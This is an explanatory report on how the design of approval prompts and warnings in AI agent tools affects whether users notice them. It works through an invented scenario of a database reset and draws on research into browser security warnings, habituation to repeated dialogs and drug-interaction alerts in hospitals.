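# How interface design affects users' attention to warnings in AI agent tools

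## What an agent tool shows its user and how a warning can be missed

An agent tool is software in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or using a browser. The user follows the work on a display that mixes several kinds of text, which may include a warning, for instance that a command will delete data. Whether the user notices the warning depends partly on the user and partly on the design of the display. Much of the relevant research is older than agent tools. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor traces work on effective warnings back at least to experiments on the colours of railway signals at Yale University between 1904 and 1906. Later researchers studied product labels, web browsers and hospital software, and most of the terms in this section come from their work.

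### A session with forty requests

In this invented example, Mira, a developer at a small online shop, asks an agent tool to repair some failing tests. She uses a manual setting, so the tool needs her permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Over an hour, it requests permission forty times. The first thirty-nine are harmless requests to edit a file or run the tests. The fortieth is to run `npm run db:reset`, with the description "Reset the test database". But Mira's machine has no test database, so if she approves, the script will reset the shop's live one and delete the customers' orders.

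The display contained several clues. In the conversation, the exchange of messages between Mira and the agent, the latest message read, "The tests need a clean database. I will reset it and run them again." The trace, the displayed record of the agent's stated reasoning and its actions, included the sentence "No test settings found, so the default connection applies." When the agent wrote the reset script at request 31, Mira saw a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds to or removes from a file. One of its sixty new lines loaded the address of the default database. At request 39, the agent tried the script in a mode that deletes nothing. The terminal output, the text that a command prints when it runs, was about two hundred lines long and included "warning: no test database configured, using DATABASE_URL from .env".

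A tool call is an action that the agent requests, with its exact arguments. The fortieth tool call brought up an approval prompt, which stops the agent until the user allows or denies the call. Real prompts look much like Mira's. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code gives an example with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), the line "This command requires approval" and four possible answers. Three of the answers allow the call. One allows only this call, one also allows all similar calls, and one also switches to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode has since become the default on several subscription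 plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so users on those plans now get a fully manual session like Mira's only if they choose it.

Only the approval prompt stops Mira. The conversation, the trace and the terminal output scroll past as new text arrives. In a manual setting, the diff comes with a request to approve the edit, so she had to answer, but she could do so without reading all sixty lines. Tools also hide some text. For example, VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, collapses the details of tool calls in the conversation by default, and Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* advises users to expand them before approving a call. Changes can also bypass the diff when agents alter files through scripts or terminal commands. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* cautions that a tool's list of changes may not include these.

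Not every tool call brings up a prompt. According to Microsoft, whether one appears depends on the permission level and the user's saved approvals. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes settings that skip confirmation even for potentially destructive actions. If Mira had answered an early prompt by allowing every command that begins with `npm run`, the reset would have gone ahead without a prompt.

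### Active and passive warnings

Cranor places security messages on a scale from active to passive. The most active messages stop the user from continuing a task until she responds. Cranor's example is a version of Firefox that refused to load a suspected fraudulent site unless the user clicked to override the block. The most passive messages only change an icon's colour. Sounds and animations that attract attention without blocking the task fall in between. In this report, an active warning interrupts the user and requires a response before work continues, while a passive warning lets the user continue without responding.

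An approval prompt is an active warning only if it names a danger. Mira's prompt interrupted her but named none. The closest thing to a warning was a passive line in the terminal output of the previous command. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four components of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, a description of the hazard, the consequences of exposure to it, and directions for avoiding it. Mira's prompt had none of these, and the terminal line had only a signal word and a partial description of the hazard.

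### Noticed, understood, believed, acted on

Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), a widely used account of how a warning does or does not lead to action. In the model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to process it. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* lists the receiver's stages as attention switch, attention maintenance, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. A block at any stage can end the process. A blog post at Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reduces these stages to whether a person sees a warning, understands it, believes it and is motivated to act on it. Cranor, whose own framework builds on C-HIP, adds that people may skip or repeat steps, so the stages work better as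 a checklist than as a strict sequence.

Mira can miss the terminal line in two ways. She may never look at it, because it is one line in two hundred or because the tool has folded the output away. Or she may catch the word "warning" and move on before reading the rest, which is a failure of attention maintenance. According to Wogalter and colleagues, the features that matter here are size, contrast, colour, borders, nearby clutter, and closeness to the hazard in space and time. They cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. Mira's warning came with the harmless trial run instead, and it had scrolled away by the time the dangerous call arrived.

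Even if Mira reads "Using DATABASE_URL from .env", she will understand the warning only if she knows that the `.env` file on this machine holds the address of the live database. Cranor separates two failures here: a user may not recognize the hazard, or may recognize it but not know what to do about it. Mira could understand that the script has picked the wrong database and still not know how to set up the right one.

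A user who notices the warning may still not believe it. The terminal has printed warnings all afternoon, mostly about outdated packages, and none of them has mattered. The prompt also contradicts this warning, since it describes a reset of the *test* database. Cranor expects users to take an indicator less seriously after it has been wrong. She notes that experts sometimes do worse than novices because they are more likely to second-guess a warning and wrongly conclude that the risk is small.

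Mira may notice, understand and believe the warning and still approve the call. She has a deadline, setting up a test database would take half an hour, and she is counting on last night's backup. She may also intend to deny the call but press the wrong key. Cranor, following the psychologist James Reason, calls this a slip.

Designers need to know which of these happened, because the fixes differ. A red border around the terminal line could help a user who overlooked it, but it would do little for one who read the line without knowing what `.env` contains.

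### Why users stop reading

The most familiar reason is habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Mira's fortieth prompt has the same frame, wording and buttons as the thirty-nine before it, and nothing bad followed any of those. Habituation carries over mainly to things that look alike, so a prompt that looked clearly different could bring some of the response back. Cranor worries that users who learn to ignore frequent active warnings about minor risks may also ignore similar warnings about severe ones.

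Alert fatigue is a broader term for the decline in people's response to alerts when they receive many, whether because of repetition, workload or low relevance. The term comes mainly from medicine. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) attributes alert fatigue to the number of alerts and to the fact that most have no clinical importance, so clinicians rightly ignore the typical alert but then ignore the critical one too. Habituation can contribute, but a user can also tire of forty prompts that all look different. In that case, showing fewer prompts might help, but redesigning them will not help much.

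Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. Here the user has grown used to the agent itself. Mira might skip the fortieth prompt because the agent's last thirty-nine proposals were fine, and she might skim its diffs for the same reason in a tool with no prompts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A developer who answers e-mail while the agent works is in that situation.

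All three differ from a deliberate decision not to read. Suppose Mira decided at the outset to approve everything because she believed she was working on an isolated copy of the shop with no live data. If she had been right, her policy would have been sensible, since reading forty prompts would have taken time and protected nothing. The loss results from her false belief. A user with such a policy can usually say what it is, and she will drop it when the stakes change, which nobody should expect of a user who has simply stopped seeing the prompts.

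The tool records that Mira approved request 40 after 1.4 seconds, but not why she approved it. She may have pressed the key out of habit, been worn down by the number of requests, trusted the agent, or followed her policy. The short time is only weak evidence of inattention, since `npm run db:reset` takes about a second to read, and she could have read it carefully and misunderstood it.

A longer record of a user's responses can narrow the possible explanations for a missed warning. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, discuss a study of overrides, cases in which a clinician dismisses an alert and goes ahead. Override rates varied a good deal between types of alert. Drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of *inappropriate* overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues argue that similar rates for every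 type would have pointed more strongly to fatigue, and that the uneven pattern may instead reflect clinicians who misjudged one type of alert, or a poor design of that type. Similarly, if a user of an agent tool approves database commands exactly as fast and as often as test runs, they are probably not reading either. If they slow down for database commands, they are distinguishing between the two, though perhaps badly.

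### The four outcomes of a decision

An approval prompt has two answers, and a request is either dangerous or harmless, which gives four outcomes.

| | User denies | User approves |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | Danger denied: the harm does not happen | Danger approved: the harm goes ahead |
| Harmless request | Harmless request denied: the work is delayed | Harmless request approved: the work continues |

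The approval rate is calculated from the total of the right-hand column, so it doesn't show which row each approval came from. In Mira's session, a perfect reader approves 39 of the 40 requests, or 97.5%, and a user who reads nothing approves all 40, or 100%. A third user rejects one harmless edit because she dislikes the style of the code, then carelessly approves the database reset and loses the orders. Her approval rate is also 97.5%, the same as the perfect reader's.

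In general, let *b* be the base rate, the share of all requests that are in fact dangerous. Let *u* be the unsafe approval rate, the share of requests that should have been denied but were approved, and let *d* be the share of harmless requests that the user denies. The approval rate is then

$A = bu + (1-b)(1-d)$.

If *d* stays the same, *A* differs by only *b* between users who catch every danger ($u=0$) and users who catch none ($u=1$). Dangerous requests are presumably rare in ordinary work. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and users deny 3% of harmless requests for their own reasons, then users who catch every danger approve 96.9% of requests, and users who catch none approve 97.0%. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, which is consistent with either group.

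The unsafe approval rate is much more informative, but it also has limits. Measuring it requires knowing which requests were dangerous, which in practice usually means that experimenters plant them. A user who denies everything gets a perfect score of zero, so the rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests denied. The rate also doesn't distinguish users who never saw the warning from those who read it and misunderstood it. Separating the two groups takes another measurement, such as asking users afterwards what they saw or recording where they looked. Cranor mentions an eye-tracking study that found most people visiting secure websites did not try to look for the browser's lock icon.

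Medicine has had the same problem for longer. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported override rates and ten reported acceptance rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. They propose instead measuring alert fatigue as a substantial and lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes, though they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Applying this measure to an agent tool would mean comparing a user's answers with the same user's earlier answers to similar requests, and someone would still have to judge which answers were right.

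## Browser security warnings and experiments with repeated dialogs

Browsers are a good source of data on how people respond to warnings because browser makers can count real decisions by millions of people. Chrome and Firefox collect usage statistics from users who agree to share them. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used these statistics to study 25,405,944 displays of security warnings, most of them in May and June 2013.

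### How often users click through

The study covered malware, phishing and SSL warnings. A malware warning appears when a site is on a list of sites that serve harmful software, and a phishing warning appears when a site is listed for impersonating another to steal passwords or other data. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot confirm that an encrypted connection leads to the right server. Each filled the page and blocked the site until the user left or clicked through, so all three were active warnings. The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which the user continued to the site.

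| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% (pre-release version) | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at five of the six warnings. Earlier laboratory work had suggested that users heeded warnings much less often. In one experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through an SSL warning without reading it. But in another, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

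Whether a click-through rate is too high depends on how often the warning is correct. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct, so their ideal rate is close to zero. But a badly configured server triggers the same SSL warning as an attack. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate for SSL warnings therefore counts users who ignored a real risk together with users who correctly dismissed a false alarm. An agent tool's approval rate likewise counts mistaken approvals together with correct ones.

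Clickthrough rates for the two SSL warnings differ by 37 points. Akhawe and Felt doubted that the number of clicks explained much of this difference, although Chrome's warning took one click to pass and Firefox's took three. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users still clicked through them more often. Also, 84% of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on the SSL warning made the third. Perhaps users decide once and then click as often as they have to. Extra steps probably have some effect, though. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) puts the gain from them at 2–15%, depending on how complex each step is.

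Another possible explanation for the difference in click-through rates was whether the browser remembered a user's earlier choice. Once a user had accepted a faulty site, Firefox by default did not warn her about it again, while Chrome warned her on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. For the same visits, her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox, where she sees two warnings and clicks through one, and 90% in Chrome, where she sees ten and clicks through nine.

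Chrome also didn't let users bypass the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its count left out some warnings that users would probably have heeded. This could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point difference between the browsers. In a later test described by Felt and colleagues, the share of users who turned back rose from about 30% to 44% when Chrome displayed a version of Firefox's warning. A field experiment indicated that warning design explained a third to a half of the difference.

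#### Signs of attention

Some of the data suggest that users read at least part of the warning. Chrome's main text named the specific problem, and the click-through rate varied by problem: 81.8% when the computer did not trust the certificate's issuer, 62.8% when the name on the certificate did not match the site, and 57.4% when the certificate had expired. Firefox showed this information only in a second dialog, and its click-through rate varied little by type of error. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details".

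Other data suggest that users acted hastily. Among Chrome users who saw an SSL warning, 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users were also fastest to click through the most common error, an untrusted issuer. They clicked through about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for mismatched names and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. It may be, but someone who opens the same misconfigured office site every morning would also click through quickly, and may be right to do so each time.

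Some groups of users thought to be more technically skilled clicked through browser warnings more often, which is a concern for anyone who designs tools for developers. On Linux, 34.8% of Firefox users clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's nightly test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the ordinary version. The pattern is not consistent, since Linux users of Chrome clicked through a smaller share of malware warnings than Windows users did. Akhawe and Felt also only assumed that people who choose test versions have more skill.

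### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

Google then tried to improve the Chrome SSL warning. Felt and colleagues had two goals, which they measured separately. The first was comprehension, meaning that users know where the threat comes from, what data is at risk and how likely a false alarm is. The second was adherence, meaning that users do not proceed past the warning. They preferred comprehension and treated adherence as the fallback.

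The redesigned warning used short text without technical terms, as the warning literature advises. Its title changed from "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" to "Your connection is not private". The text below the title included one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

To test comprehension, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys, each with a picture of a warning. One question asked what might happen if the reader ignored the error while checking e-mail. The choices were that the computer might get malware or, correctly, that a hacker might read the e-mail. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% answered correctly. With the new text, 49.2% did, which is about the rate expected from random guessing. Another question asked which information a hacker might see if the reader ignored an error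 on a bank's website. Only 18% of those who saw the new text correctly chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text, while 65% chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Respondents correctly rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, but they did so with every browser's text.

To measure adherence to the warnings, Felt and colleagues ran a month-long experiment on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. They combined the new text with the old design so they could separate the effect of the text from that of the design.

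| Text | Design | Users who turned back | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new wording added about one point, and the new layout added about 26. The two choices looked equally important in the old layout. The new one had a bright blue button that led back to safety, and it hid the link to proceed until the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design. They had expected yellow to work better than grey, but it worked worse.

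The grey version became the standard warning in Chrome 37. Among ordinary users, adherence rose from 37% of 24.7 million warnings to 62% of 20.2 million, and it was 61% several months later. This suggests that novelty alone didn't cause the increase, but most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, which may have been too few for the novelty to wear off.

A warning can change what people do even if they don't understand the danger much better. Many of the additional users who turned back presumably took the blue button as advice and followed it. This protects them when the advice is good, but it doesn't help them tell a real attack from a misconfigured server. Felt and colleagues also could not tell whether adherence was higher during real attacks.

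### Interruption and resemblance

Usage statistics contain no information about the person at the screen. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) watched sixty people, one at a time, who believed they were in a study of online shopping. Each participant bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit card, then checked their e-mail for the order confirmation. The experimenters had also sent a fake message with a link to a site that imitated the shop's login page. The outcome depended on which browser the participant used.

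| Warning | Participants | Entered their details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning was no better than no warning. It was a small pop-up box that users could only dismiss, and it could take up to five seconds to appear. If the user had started typing by then, the keystrokes closed it. Six of the ten participants missed a warning because they were looking at the keyboard or the input box. Two of those six missed both warnings and didn't know that any had appeared.

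This is good evidence that a warning should interrupt the task, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interruption. The passive warning also appeared late, disappeared too easily and made no recommendation, and only ten people saw it. A passive warning that stayed on the screen might have worked better.

Interruption does not easily explain the difference between the two active warnings, since both blocked the page. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with 4 of 20 in the Firefox group. Many of these Internet Explorer users had seen it, or thought they had, on sites they trusted. Egelman and colleagues suspect that they confused it with Internet Explorer's very similar page for expired certificates, which are usually harmless. Participants who recognized a warning were less likely to read it fully ($r=-0.309$) and more likely to ignore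 it ($r=0.506$). However, the study grouped participants by the browser they already used rather than at random. If these correlations combine the groups, they may partly reflect other differences between Firefox and Internet Explorer.

A dialog's resemblance to familiar ones affects how people respond to consent requests as well as to warnings. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied the wording and appearance of a consent dialog for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that stressed the user's freedom to choose made people less likely to consent. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it looked like a software licence agreement, apparently because they had learned from years of such agreements to press the button without reading.

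Some participants came to no harm even though they hadn't read the warning, because closing it had the same effect as heeding it. Two people in the active Internet Explorer group closed the warning at once, went back to the e-mail and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times and concluded that the website was broken.

### When the same dialog keeps coming back

None of these studies controlled how often a person had seen a warning. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, did, and they also tested designs that might counteract the effect. They called these designs attractors. An attractor draws the eye to the one field in a dialog that matters for the decision. Some were purely visual, such as yellow text on black. Others held the user up until a delay had passed or she had done something:

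- **Animated connector with delay:** a yellow highlight moved from the button to the important field, and the button stayed disabled for five seconds.
- **Progressive reveal:** the contents of the field disappeared and came back letter by letter.
- **Swipe:** the user had to move the mouse across the text in the field.
- **Type:** the user had to retype the text, with pasting disabled.

The holding-up began only when the mouse moved over the risky option. Cancelling was always possible at once.

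#### First exposure

Two experiments tested the attractors on people who had not seen them before. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, agreed to review three games. The third game's site displayed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for half of the participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for the other half. In total, 2,277 participants reached the dialog.

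With the plain dialog, 64 of 101 people (63%) installed the software from Microsoft and 53 of 87 (61%) installed it from Miicr0s0ft, so the misspelled name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the name, 50 of 84 (60%) still installed the genuine software, but only 31 of 96 (32%) installed the suspicious software. The animated connector with a five-second delay had similar results, at 60% and 31%. Both designs mainly reduced installations of the suspicious software, which is better than reducing installations in general.

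Afterwards, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list. Among those who installed the suspicious software, 44 of the 53 who saw the plain dialog could not identify the name, compared with only 8 of the 31 who had to retype it. The other 23 had typed "Miicr0s0ft" and could recall it, but had installed the software anyway. In the pilot work, people who recognized the odd name and went ahead often explained that their antivirus software would protect them. Highlighting the name more would not have changed their decision, since they had already noticed it.

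The second, smaller experiment showed 573 participants a request for permission either to store a website cookie or to read every file on the computer. The results were weaker. Only retyping worked statistically significantly better than the plain dialog, and only after the researchers excluded people who had known what they were granting. Doubling the delay from five to ten seconds seemed pointless because it reduced harmless grants as much as dangerous ones. A long wait may just make people give up.

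#### After many repetitions

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants to answer a dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. They did not present it as a real security warning, because people who saw the same warning dozens of times would guess what the study was about. One field in the dialog showed a running count of how many dialogs the participant had dismissed. Participants did not need the count to respond, since "No" was disabled and only "Yes" worked. Then, without notice, an instruction to click "No" replaced the count.

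Participants whose dialog delayed them were two to three times as likely to notice the message the first time it appeared as those with a plain dialog. Yellow-on-black text did surprisingly well in the first two experiments, where people saw it once, but Bravo-Lillo and colleagues came to doubt that it works once people are used to it.

Every participant in this experiment had gone through a long run of repetitions, so the results showed which designs worked best among habituated people but not how much the repetition had reduced their attention. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Harder to Ignore?* and added groups who saw the dialog only a few times before it changed. With the plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the attractors also became less effective. The two that did not both forced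 the user to interact with the text that changed, as swiping and retyping do.

It makes sense that swiping and retyping still worked after the dialog was repeated. People can learn to wait out a delay while thinking about something else, or to ignore a colour, but it is harder to retype a sentence without noticing that it has changed. However, in the first two experiments, retyping was the slowest design and swiping the second slowest, even for people who had nothing to worry about.

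One objection to the experiment is that the researchers paid participants to click quickly and showed them a field that didn't matter until it changed. Ignoring such a field is reasonable, so the threefold fall may include people who had sensibly decided to stop reading it, and the experiment does not distinguish them from people whose attention had faded. It does show that people in both groups will miss the change, and that some designs will still get their attention.

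### Changing the look and the timing

A designer can make the warning itself change from one display to the next, rather than making the user do something. The hope is that people will take longer to get used to it. Anthony Vance of Brigham Young University, who has studied habituation to warnings with Bonnie Anderson and others, presented this idea at a security conference in 2017. Small but noticeable changes, such as zooming or jiggling, make an alert harder to ignore, according to CIO (2017), a technology magazine that covered his talk.

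In older work summarized by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, Kim and Wogalter found that people became more alert when a new design replaced a familiar warning, but that habituation returned when the old design came back. This suggests that a single redesign increases attention only for a while. To keep the benefit, a tool would have to keep varying the warning, and users could eventually get used to the variation too.

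In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) also examined how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings that look similar. The mix-up in Internet Explorer was between two warnings, but this problem could be wider because computers display far more routine messages than warnings. If they all use the same box and buttons, users may already be habituated to a rare warning the first time it appears. Making warnings move would help only if routine messages did not move too.

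A warning's timing, as well as its appearance, affects whether users pay attention to it. Pindrop, a security company, reports that Vance worked with Chrome engineers to find better moments to show a message, such as just after a video ends or while a page is loading. Users were significantly less likely to ignore a message when dual-task interference, the loss of performance from handling two tasks at once, was low. This effect doesn't depend on repetition, so a user can miss even her first warning if it appears while she is typing, as the passive Internet Explorer warning did.

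### The reasons users give

Akhawe and Felt suggested that researchers ask users what they were thinking, using a browser extension that shows a short survey after a naturally occurring warning. Psychologists call this method experience sampling, and Reeder, Felt and colleagues used it in the field in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*. The method has an advantage over a laboratory interview because the user has just made a real decision about a site she wanted to visit.

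Egelman and colleagues had asked their shoppers the same question, and the answers do not all point to habituation. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those," and another had seen such warnings daily. These two answers fit habituation. But a third participant had seen the warning before and said it had been a false positive every time. That is a belief about the warning's reliability, based on experience, and a person can hold it while paying full attention. All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they did not trust it.

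Other explanations were unrelated to repetition. Several participants trusted the shop, and so trusted what they took to be its website. One checked the address, found "amazonaccounts" in it and judged it genuine. One trusted the warning but reasoned that the danger could not be great if the browser still offered a way to continue. At least four mentioned that the e-mail had come just after a purchase, which made it plausible. These people noticed the warning but misjudged it, so a design that only attracted more attention would probably not have helped most of them.

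Stated reasons can be unreliable, because a person who clicked without thinking may not know why and may offer a sensible reason when asked. Claiming to have distrusted a warning is also more flattering than admitting to not having looked at it. The recall question in the Silverlight experiment partly avoids this problem because it tests what people saw rather than what they say about themselves. Most of those who accepted the fake publisher with the plain dialog could not name it, which points to inattention, while most of those who accepted it with retyping could, which points to judgement. The share of failures that comes from inattention therefore depends on the design, and when a design removes much of the inattention, the remaining failures come mostly from people who saw the clue and went on anyway.

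### From browser warnings to approval prompts

Most Chrome users saw one SSL warning a month or fewer, while Mira answered forty prompts in an hour. In the field, three quarters or more of users heeded malware and phishing warnings, but they rarely saw one. Mira's session is more like the experiment in which people dismissed the same box over and over and the share who noticed a change fell to a third. The match isn't exact, because the running count in that experiment was always useless, whereas the command in an approval prompt is different each time and sometimes worth reading.

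Another difference is that a malware warning reports a danger and is nearly always right, while an approval prompt usually reports only that the agent is requesting an action, which is nearly always harmless. In this respect, the approval prompt is most like the Chrome SSL warning, which has many false alarms and a 70.2% click-through rate.

This also limits the use of opinionated design. Turning back from a website usually does little harm, so Google could push everyone towards the blue button, but denying an agent's request stops the work. Suppose a redesigned prompt raised the denial rate for every request by 27 percentage points, as the new Chrome warning did. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, the user would be 27 points more likely to stop it, but would also block about 270 more harmless requests. The user would probably switch the prompts off within a day. A strong visual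 push makes sense only when there is already reason to think a request is dangerous.

The findings about resemblance apply almost unchanged to AI agent tools, where a warning can resemble the tool's routine notifications as well as earlier prompts. Giving rare, risky requests a different look should help, provided that look is used rarely.

Swiping and retyping remained effective when the dialog was repeated. But if Mira had to retype every command, she would lose much of the time that the agent saves her, and over weeks rather than minutes she might learn to copy the letters without thinking. Retyping one request in forty would take only a few seconds, but it would direct her attention to the wrong place. In the Silverlight dialog, the field that people had to retype contained the clue. Mira could type `npm run db:reset` perfectly and still not know which database it would reset, because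 the prompt doesn't show that. An attractor can draw the user's eyes to a field, but the tool has to put the right information there first. Even then, the Chrome experiments suggest that a clearer sentence may improve her understanding only a little.

The option to allow all similar calls is a direct counterpart to Firefox's memory feature. It spares the user repeated prompts, which should preserve some of her attention for the rest. It also changes the statistics, as Akhawe and Felt described. If Mira saves her approval of test runs, those easy approvals are no longer counted, so her approval rate falls even though she is no more careful than before. Anyone comparing approval rates between two tools, or two versions of one tool, needs to know which approvals each one saves.

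An approval prompt may have an advantage in timing because the agent waits for an answer. Mira can finish her e-mail before attending to the prompt, which a shopper could not do with a box that closed at the next keystroke. This advantage disappears if the prompt takes over the keyboard while she is typing and accepts whatever key she presses next as an answer.

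## Drug alerts in hospitals: overrides and severity levels

Medical software has interrupted clinicians with alerts similar to Mira's prompts for about thirty years. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks it against the drugs the patient already takes. If a pair appears on a list of known interactions, an alert interrupts the order. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes the version that Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, introduced in 1996. Each alert named the two drugs, described the interaction and recommended an action. The doctor could accept the recommendation, or type a reason to override the alert and continue with the order.

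Like an approval prompt, such an alert stops the work until someone responds. It comes up often, and dismissing it is usually, but not always, harmless. One of the pairs Paterno lists is sildenafil (Viagra) and a nitrate, a type of heart drug, which together can cause a life-threatening fall in blood pressure. The drug alert is better than Mira's prompt in one respect, because it identifies a specific hazard, but clinicians still override most drug alerts.

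### Why an override is not an error

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

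Many of these overrides are correct. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overrides in primary care and judged 68.2% of them appropriate and the rest, about 158, inappropriate, even though they had sampled the clinicians who overrode the most alerts. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it didn't matter for that patient. By that standard, a doctor who responded correctly to every alert would override about 91% of them, more than the pooled average override rate.

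The logs can also count a successful alert as a failure because they record only the override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a physician may override an alert and then stop one of the drugs later or order a follow-up heart tracing.

Other overrides are clearly inappropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

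### Workload or repetition

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue, in which people respond less when they receive many alerts. One was cognitive overload, in which a clinician has too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other was desensitization, also called habituation.

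The data came from primary care clinics in and around New York, not hospitals. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 clinicians received 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders, which recommend routine care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening. The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. There were too many to judge the usefulness of each one, so the researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts and reminders. A repeat was one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

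The model predicts how many alerts a clinician accepts. If clinician *i* receives $N_i$ alerts and accepts $Y_i$ of them, then

$\log E[Y_i] = \log N_i + \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots$

where each *x* is a characteristic of the clinician or her work, such as the number of visits a year. Raising $x_1$ by one unit multiplies the expected acceptance rate by $e^{\beta_1}$, so a value of 1 means no association. For reminders, the results after adjustment for the other characteristics were:

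| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance rate multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Share of repeats higher by 5 percentage points | 0.90 | 0.86–0.95 |
| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 | 1.00–1.02 |

These are relative changes. A clinician who accepts 20% of her reminders would accept 14% if she received one more per visit. If she started at the median of 3.2 reminders per visit, the number she accepts would fall from 0.64 to 0.59 per visit. If the association is causal, adding a reminder to a screen that already shows several lowers the total number that clinicians act on.

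The link between reminders and overrides may not be causal, or overrides may partly cause the reminders. When a clinician overrides a reminder to order a test, the test stays undone, so the reminder presumably comes back at a later visit. Clinicians who override often would therefore see more repeats and more reminders per visit.

Some of the fall may also come from how acceptance is measured, since the rate counts repeats together with new reminders. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats, which may only mean that they stuck to their decision. If clinicians never accepted a repeat, raising the share of repeats from the median of 26.2% to 31.2% would lower the overall acceptance rate by about 7%, even if their response to new reminders stayed the same. That is close to the 10% in the table, but the real contribution must be smaller because clinicians did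 accept some repeats.

The number of visits a year made no visible difference, but a yearly total is a poor measure of pressure because a part-time doctor can have a low total and still have busy afternoons. The data did not include time pressure or interruptions.

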